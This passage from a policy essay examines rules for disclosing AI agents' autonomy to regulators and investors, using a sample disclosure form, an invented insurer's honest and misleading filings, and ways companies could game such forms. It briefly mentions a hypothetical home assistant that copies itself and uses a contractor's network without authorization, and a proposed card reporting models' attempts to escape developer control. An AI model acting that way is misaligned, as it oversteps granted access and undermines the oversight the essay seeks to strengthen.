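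All 14 actions punished overstatement, partly because of how the cases were chosen and partly because the agencies involved exist to protect investors and consumers. A fairer test is whether anyone has punished a company for telling a regulator that its product was less autonomous than it was.

Neither of the two closest cases is publicly known to have produced a finding that a company misclassified its system's autonomy. California's DMV acted on Tesla's advertising but did not challenge its Level 2 label, and the complaint that OpenAI had wrongly denied its model's long-range autonomy appears not to have led to a ruling.

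Governments can punish understatement severely. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty in the US and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties for hiding its diesel cars' emissions. But regulators had a legal limit and a standard test for emissions, and they have no equivalent for an agent's autonomy.

General laws against lying don't fill the gap well. In the US it is a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency. Securities law also covers statements that are literally true but misleading, and some of its provisions require only negligence. The SEC could therefore act on Presto's 95% figure even though it was arguably accurate for restaurant staff at some locations. A company that gave a safety regulator a similarly convenient number could say that it had answered truthfully, unless the reporting law itself banned misleading answers.

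### Whether investors need standard categories

SEC chairman Paul Atkins thinks the existing rules are enough. They already require companies to tell investors what is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor's decision, and Atkins has argued against adding specific requirements for each new technology. Staff guidance from June 2024 took a similar approach. According to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026), the staff said they would consider whether a company's AI disclosures reflected its own risks, described current or planned uses, and had a reasonable basis for claims about the technology's prospects.

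The record gives Atkins considerable support. Agencies won or settled all these cases, almost always without an official definition, and a general ban on misleading statements can cover tricks that nobody anticipated. A badly written category could even protect the company. If the law had required Presto to report "the share of orders completed without help from restaurant staff", its method of counting would have complied.

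On 4 December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, report how their boards oversee it, and separately report its material effects on internal operations and on consumers. The committee described companies' existing disclosures as uneven. Its recommendation doesn't bind the SEC.

It would also fall well short of a disclosure taxonomy, because each company would write its own definition. WisdomTree did this in 2022, and its funds could then hold gas utilities and truthfully say they excluded fossil fuels. Readers could at least compare the definitions, and the SEC could enforce them. But, as with the internal taxonomies that Debevoise recommends, investors still couldn't compare one company's agents with another's.

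Materiality is a more serious limit on both positions. Suppose a retailer with $10 billion in revenue has an agent that pays out $5 million a year in refunds. That is 0.05% of revenue, so investors may not care how the agent works, and the retailer may never mention it. A customer whose account the agent can empty would care a great deal, but investor protection rules weren't designed to inform customers or safety regulators.

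Relying on general rules is also slow. Presto began making misleading statements in November 2021, corrected them two years later, and received the order in January 2025. If there had been a standard definition of an intervention that covered every person involved, wherever they worked, investors could have asked Presto in 2022 to report interventions under it. The definition would also have made it harder for Presto's executives to spend months debating which term to use.

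For claims to investors, it seems better to require a standard figure in addition to the general ban on misleading claims, without giving immunity to a company that files the figure correctly but misleads people in other ways. The case for standard categories is stronger for reports to regulators, because almost nothing in the existing record would deter a company from understating an agent's autonomy.

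### Where the SEC and FTC stand now

The SEC has shown no sign of writing such categories, but it says it is watching what companies disclose. David Woodcock, its enforcement director, told Reuters in an interview published on 30 October 2026 that the agency's main concern is "accurate disclosures about material information", according to EconoTimes. Reuters didn't identify any company or filing under examination. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the agency's lawyers are looking for companies that fail to properly disclose their use of AI. That wording could cover companies that hide their reliance on agents as well as those that exaggerate it.

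The FTC has become less willing to restrict what AI products can do. In 2024 it barred Rytr, a maker of AI writing software, from offering a tool that generated customer reviews, reasoning that users could post them as fakes. In December 2025 the agency set that order aside, saying the complaint had failed to meet the legal requirements and the order burdened innovation. The case didn't concern Rytr's claims about its product, so the reversal doesn't protect a company that exaggerates. The same FTC leadership had earlier brought the case over Workado's 98% claim.

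In August 2025 the FTC also sued Air AI, which sold software that was supposed to replace human sales and customer service staff. The product is close to what companies now call an agent, but the suit centers on promises about earnings, business growth and refunds, so it may do little to settle how to measure autonomy. The Presto case remains more useful as a precedent because it involved the rate of human intervention.

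The FTC's newest investigation could lead to a case that punishes understatement, the kind missing so far. According to CBS News, the agency confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives under its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC could bring a case over understatement if it found that a company had played down what its models do without permission. That case would probably concern public statements, however, so another law would have to deal with a false category in a confidential regulatory filing.

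## A sample disclosure form tested against known ways of gaming

A law against understating an agent's autonomy would need a form precise enough to make a misleading answer a false one. The form below is only an illustration, not an official proposal. It uses the five user-role levels of Feng and colleagues: a person does the work with the agent's help at level 1, approves its important actions at level 4 and only watches at level 5. The company files every quarter and answers separately for each kind of task:

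1. **Coverage.** The filing covers all the software that handles the task from start to finish, including contractors' software, whatever the company calls it.
2. **Highest level.** The company reports the highest level that any employee or customer could have switched on during the quarter.
3. **Share at each level.** The company reports what share of completed tasks ran at each level. If nobody opened the file before an important action, the task counts as level 5.
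4. **Intervention rate.** The company divides the tasks that any person corrected, completed or stopped by all completed tasks. Contractors count as people, wherever they work.
5. **Enforced access.** The company exports the agent's permissions and payment limits from the systems that enforce them.
6. **Blocked actions.** The regulator lists dangerous actions for that kind of agent, and the company marks the ones its software blocks.
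7. **Period and changes.** The answers cover the whole quarter. The company must file again before any change that raises the agent's level or widens its access.
8. **One filing.** Regulators and investors get the same answers, and any public claim about the agent's independence must show its levels and intervention rate.

### One insurer, two filings

Suppose an insurer's agent handles 10,000 claims a month. It settles 6,000 small claims, up to $1,000 each, by itself. For 3,000 medium claims, up to $10,000 each, it proposes a decision that an adjuster clicks to approve, but adjusters open only 2,700 of those files. Adjusters decide the 1,000 largest claims themselves and use the agent to summarize documents.

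Real companies divide work in similar ways. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the automation company Dayos handles its own IT requests. Its agent resolves 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and doesn't handle the riskiest 10%.

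People step in on 1,570 of the insurer's claims each month. They correct 120 small claims after customers complain, change or refuse 450 medium ones, and complete all 1,000 large ones.

A second insurer runs the same agent with the same results, but it wants to report a low autonomy level to the regulator and a low intervention rate to investors. A supervisor there approves each day's small payments in a batch with one click.

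| Field | Honest filing | Misleading filing | What contradicts the misleading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All the software that handles a claim | None needed, because this is only a "claims assistant" | It pays claims |
| Highest level | 5 for small and medium claims, because a manager can raise the agent's limit to $10,000; 1 for large claims | 4 for small and medium claims, because company policy requires approval | The menu that changes the limit |
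| Share at each level | 63% at level 5, 27% at level 4, 10% at level 1 | 90% at level 4, 10% at level 1 | Nobody opened 6,300 of the files |
| Intervention rate | 15.7% (1,570 of 10,000 claims) | 0.8% (1,570 of the agent's 200,000 steps) | The form's definition, which counts claims |
| Enforced access | Reads claims and medical records, pays claims, changes customers' bank details | Reads and pays claims | The permissions on the agent's login |
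| Blocked actions | Paying over $10,000; canceling a policy | Prescribing drugs; hiring staff | The regulator's list, which contains neither |
| Period and changes | The whole quarter, with no changes | The last day of the quarter, when the limit was $100 | The log of setting changes |
| One filing | Quotes the filed figures to investors | Tells investors that the agent "settles 90% of claims by itself" | Its own answer that people approve those claims |

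The second insurer could defend many of these answers on a vaguer form. A supervisor did approve the payments, and 0.8% is the correct share of steps. Those answers are false on this form, which makes them easier to punish.

The first insurer also has to admit that its adjusters approved 300 medium claims without opening the files. Those claims therefore count as level 5, along with the 6,000 small ones. The insurer can reduce the level 5 count by getting adjusters to open the files.

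### Eight moves against the form

A company can still try to change what the answers describe. Most of these moves have a precedent:

| Move | Closest precedent | Field that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting one agent into several modest ones | ExxonMobil's data-repair system, whose agents rate 3 for capability separately and 4 together | Coverage |
| Nominal approval | DWS's ESG policy, which some senior managers had never heard of | Share at each level |
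| Restricting settings on the filing date | Volkswagen's cars, which ran their emission controls fully only during tests | Highest level; period and changes |
| Choosing a favorable denominator | Banks' green asset ratios, which rose when the rules removed small companies from the total | Intervention rate |
| Renaming the agent an assistant | Funds that replaced "sustainable" with words such as "screened" | Coverage |
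| Stopping just below a threshold | Cars engineered to clear a fuel-economy cutoff | Share at each level, as an exact figure |
| Raising autonomy by a later update | OpenAI's newer models, which worked alone for days within six months of its claim that it had no evidence of long-range autonomy | Period and changes |
| Making the inflated claim elsewhere | Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" advertising for a Level 2 system | One filing |

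#### Splitting the agent

ExxonMobil wasn't trying to deceive anyone, but rating the whole system, as it does, is the remedy here. Splitting shouldn't be banned, because it often makes agents safer. IMDA, for example, advises companies that use the open-source agent OpenClaw to set up several agents with narrow roles instead of a single "all-powerful" one.

Counting agents may also become impractical. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection and consults other companies' agents. Months later, investigators find that the home network has been using a defense contractor's network without authorization. Nobody can tell which agent was responsible or how many took part. *AgentHub* (2025), a proposal for a public catalogue of agents, warns that developers may produce many "micro-agents"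 with overlapping functions.

The form avoids this problem by counting claims, so ten agents that settle a claim together get the same level as one agent that settles it alone. Hacker and Holweg (2026) argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that agents' ability to plan and act across separate systems calls for a fundamental shift in oversight. Their argument is a reason to look at the whole process.

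An insurer could still hand the payment step to another company. The form makes the insurer answer for that company's software, but the insurer may not know how the software works.

#### Approving without looking

At an August meeting of US insurance regulators, Edin Imsirovic of the credit rating agency AM Best said that insurers most consistently answered his questions about governance by saying that a human is in the loop. According to the minutes published by the regulators' national association, NAIC (2026), most of this evidence came from conversations, and he hadn't seen much documentation. He thought a company should be able to show an example of a person challenging, changing or stopping a result. An insurer with 3,000 approvals a month could meet that standard even if its adjusters read one file carefully and ignored the rest.

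IMDA suggests that companies track two better signals: how often people reject or change an agent's actions, and how long they take to review them. Low figures may mean that people are approving actions without properly checking them.

The form records whether anyone opened the file, which is easy to check but easy to fake. Adjusters could open all 3,000 medium claims for five seconds each in about four hours a month, and every approval would count. The regulator would still have to plant bad claims to find out whether anyone was reading the files.

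#### Changing the settings for a day

An agent may not have a single setting to report. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, lets each user or organization choose default permissions for each project, according to IMDA. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for that project. Disclosing only the company's default would miss most of this variation.

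The form's answers cover the whole quarter, so an insurer that tightened its settings on the last day would barely change the share of work at each level. The insurer could still delete or fail to keep the log of setting changes, so the law should treat a missing log as level 5.

#### Choosing what to divide by

The honest insurer's 15.7% would fall to 6.3% (570 of 9,000) if it left out the large claims, which people always complete. With the denominator fixed, the insurer's remaining option is to redefine a claim. It could split one car crash into separate claims for the bumper, the door and the windshield, and adjusters might correct only one of them. The form should use the same claim count as the insurer's accounts, so that inflating the count on the form would also distort the accounts.

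#### Calling it an assistant

Imsirovic told the regulators that labels such as "generative" and "agentic" don't show how much is at stake. A company should have to file the form when a model's output determines the next step or whether money moves. This requirement would cover an "assistant" that pays claims, but it would also cover some simple tools, such as a program that reads a receipt and starts a fixed payment process. A company could avoid filing by replacing the model with ordinary rules, which would be acceptable if the rules really made the decision.

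#### Stopping just short

Suppose the law requires an outside audit once an agent settles half of an insurer's claims at level 5. To cut its share from 63% to 49.9%, the insurer would need adjusters to examine 1,310 more claims a month. At five minutes each, that is about 109 hours of work, so the insurer would have to provide some real oversight. But it would probably choose the quickest claims, such as those for $20, where oversight matters least. Reporting the share of money as well as the share of claims would expose this.

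A company that sets its own threshold can leave out much more. US insurance regulators are revising a questionnaire about insurers' AI, and NAIC's *Summary of Changes* (2026) says a company may be asked to answer one part using a materiality threshold that it chooses and discloses. If the threshold applied to each claim separately, an insurer could set it at $1,000 and leave out all 6,000 small claims, which total $2.4 million a month at an average of $400 each. Regulators would know the threshold, but they wouldn't see the answers for the claims below it.

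#### Updating the agent later

A rule that required a new filing only for a new model would miss important changes. Imsirovic described tests of simulated cyberattacks in which the UK's AI Security Institute raised models' computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (small units of text). Performance improved by 59% without retraining. He concluded that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment.

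The form's trigger is a change in the agent's level or access, which covers new tools, wider permissions and higher payment limits. It doesn't directly cover a larger computing budget or a better model, but the quarterly figures would show if either led people to supervise less. The insurer may not know that its supplier has updated the model, and Imsirovic noted that companies can struggle to get a contractual right to be told about such updates.

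#### Making the claim somewhere else

The last field should stop an insurer from telling investors that its agent "settles 90% of claims by itself" while stating on the form that people approve them. It can't do much about "our AI is transforming claims", which is too vague to contradict the form. A company could also let an enthusiastic customer or market analyst make the 90% claim, and regulators would then have to show that the company had supplied it.

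### How existing formats compare

Several existing and proposed formats contain parts of this form:

| Format | Who provides the information | Autonomy | Figures from actual use | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Index cards | Outside researchers | Levels 1 to 5 since the 2025 edition | Few | The public |
| System cards | The developer | Test results, with no common scale | Few | The public |
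| Agent registries (mostly proposals) | The company responsible for the agent | A category in some proposals | Usually none | Businesses dealing with the agent, and investigators |
| Singapore's framework | The company, for its own use | Four degrees of human involvement | Rejection rates and review times | The company's managers |
| US insurance questionnaire | The insurer | Support, augmentation or automation | How much AI the insurer uses | State regulators |

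#### Agent cards and system cards

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 systems available in 2024, each on a card with 33 fields. No field gave an autonomy level, and all versions and configurations of a product shared one card. A company that supplied such a card could have raised its agent's autonomy without changing the card.

Staufer and colleagues added the level in the next edition. For platforms on which customers build agents, they described the most capable agent a customer could readily set up, much as companies must report the highest level on the form. They also judged whether an agent was general-purpose by what it could do, regardless of its advertising, so the Index included Claude Code even though it was sold as a coding tool. But outside researchers can't see how often people approve an agent's actions unless the company publishes the figure.

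Developers have better access to that information, but their system cards mostly report tests run before release. Staufer and colleagues found cards that covered the agent, not just its underlying model, for only four of 30 products: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose filling this gap with a "model deployment card" that developers could publish every quarter. It could report how long models run on their own, how often they complete tasks and how often they try to escape their developers' control. The proposal came from an August workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and other organizations. The card would come closest to the form's reporting of actual use, but it would describe a developer's models, so the insurer would still have to report what its adjusters did.

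#### Registries and identifiers

Registry proposals are mainly meant to establish who is responsible for an agent. In the scheme Hadfield and colleagues describe, a registry would link each agent to a responsible person or company and give it an identifier that works like a license plate. Others could trace the agent if it caused harm, but they would not learn its owner's identity in every transaction. A bank could also ask to see the agent's "profile", which would list its underlying models and what it is authorized to do.

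In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes three tiers of registration. The first gives an agent an identifier, the second gives its owner legal protections in return for more information, and the third requires a bond (money set aside to cover harm) and a contract for settling disputes. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the second tier would record the agent's data permissions and autonomy category. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) goes further with certification, which lets someone verify and revoke claims about an agent's tools and authorized autonomy. Certifying an agent's maximum autonomy still doesn't show how much work it does at that level.

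Researchers disagree about whether companies would register voluntarily. Werbach expects legal protections and a new insurance market to attract them without a government mandate, while Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption won't be enough. The AI Agent Index gives some support to Arbel and colleagues, since few developers responded when researchers offered to correct their entries. But responding earned those developers no legal protection, so their low response rate doesn't directly test Werbach's scheme.

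Compulsory registration can also accomplish little. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the EU's register of AI systems doesn't tie a system's behavior to its entry. The register also misses agents outside the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and those agents are probably the majority. Many technical registries are weaker still. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) describes the earliest type as a file on the agent's own web domain that lists its name, address and basic capabilities, so the company writes the description of its own agent.

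But identifiers would make the form easier to check. If every payment carried one, an auditor comparing the filing with the bank's records could tell which payments the agent had made.

#### Singapore's framework

*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), the government's January announcement, calls the framework the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents. IMDA revised the framework in May after hearing from more than 60 companies.

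The framework separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", meaning its tools and permissions. It recommends access controls over written instructions, which a model might ignore, and a central catalogue of every agent's identity and permissions. A company that followed this advice would already have much of the information the form requires.

But the framework doesn't require companies to publish any of it. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, though companies remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

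One of IMDA's examples suggests that a company's internal review can also create an incentive to choose a low level. The drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency. Projects at the lower levels get a quick review, while those at the higher levels may face technical review and testing. A team in a hurry therefore has a reason to describe its agent as less independent, even if no regulator will see the level.

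#### The US insurance questionnaire

The invented insurer might already have to answer similar questions. Twelve US states have been piloting the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a set of questions for examining how insurers use AI. Its four parts cover how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that AI, its high-risk systems and its data, according to Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*. The supplement isn't a certification, a rating or a new law, as PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* notes.

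The questionnaire relies heavily on insurers to classify their own systems. An insurer decides whether its claims system provides support, augmentation or automation, as Coverager explains in an article about one such product. For high-risk systems, NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Regulator Tool* relies on the company's own assessments of risk and materiality, though regulators can ask how the company made them. The second insurer could call its batch approvals "augmentation" and have a reasonable chance of defending that label.

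States may also change or add questions. This helps an examiner investigate a particular insurer, but it makes the answers harder to compare. The sample form instead uses fixed questions, which will sometimes fit a company poorly.

### What the form would cost

#### Records and audits

Some companies couldn't fill in the form today. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organizations couldn't clearly distinguish what people did from what AI agents did. These organizations can't calculate a reliable intervention rate until they give each agent its own login, which the paper recommends for security reasons.

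Hadfield and colleagues argue that deployment cards needn't be a heavy burden because AI developers already have most of the data. That is less true of an insurer that buys its agent from a supplier and keeps its adjusters' records in another system.

Audits would add 100 hours of work a quarter if an auditor spent 15 minutes on each of 400 randomly chosen claims. This seems reasonable for an insurer that settles 30,000 claims a quarter. Insurers may disagree, since industry groups criticized the state questionnaire before its pilot began, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test*. A single national filing would at least spare them from answering similar questions in several states.

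#### Small companies

The same audit would be excessive for a shop whose agent issues 200 refunds a month. *The Integrator Advantage* lists the minimum controls for small and medium-sized companies that use agents, including a register of agents, a permission model, an audit trail and an off switch. A shop with all of these could produce most of the answers, but many small shops have no technical employee to set them up.

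The agent's supplier could fill in the highest level and the available tools once for all its customers. Each shop would add its own permissions and a few totals from the software's log. Regulators could also exempt a shop from audits if its payment system caps the agent's total refunds at, say, $5,000 a month. Many shops would stay just below the cap, but they could qualify only by limiting the damage their agents could do, because the payment system enforces the cap.

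#### Trade secrets and fraud

If the insurer publishes its $1,000 limit, fraudsters will submit claims for $990, so the public version of the form should leave out exact limits. Hadfield and colleagues suggest tiered access for deployment cards, with some information restricted to auditors or regulators.

Every restricted field weakens the single filing, because a company could use that field to give regulators a different impression from the one investors get. The law should therefore keep the levels, shares and intervention rate public and require companies to mark each omission. Competitors would learn roughly how much of the insurer's work its agent does, but investors need to know this to judge what the insurer says about the agent.

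#### Categories that age

Between the first two editions of the AI Agent Index, researchers kept only nine documentation fields unchanged, deleted eight and added 16. Researchers can revise an index that much every year, but a legal form that changed as often would make it impossible to follow one company over time.

Agents' access is changing too. Imsirovic cited an AI Security Institute study, done with the Bank of England, of more than 177,000 agent tools. Over 16 months, tools that change something in an outside system grew from about a quarter of usage to 65%. The number of servers that can make payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. A form written before that growth might not have included a question about payments.

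Asking whether a person opened a file should stay useful longer than a list of tools or a test of what models can do, but it could also become outdated. IMDA already suggests using agents to monitor other agents, and an AI reviewer might catch more bad claims than a tired adjuster. The form would still put claims reviewed only by an AI at level 5, along with claims that nothing had checked. Regulators should therefore collect the monthly counts behind each percentage, including the number of claims an AI reviewed. If they later split level 5 in two, they could reclassify old filings without asking companies to reconstruct them.
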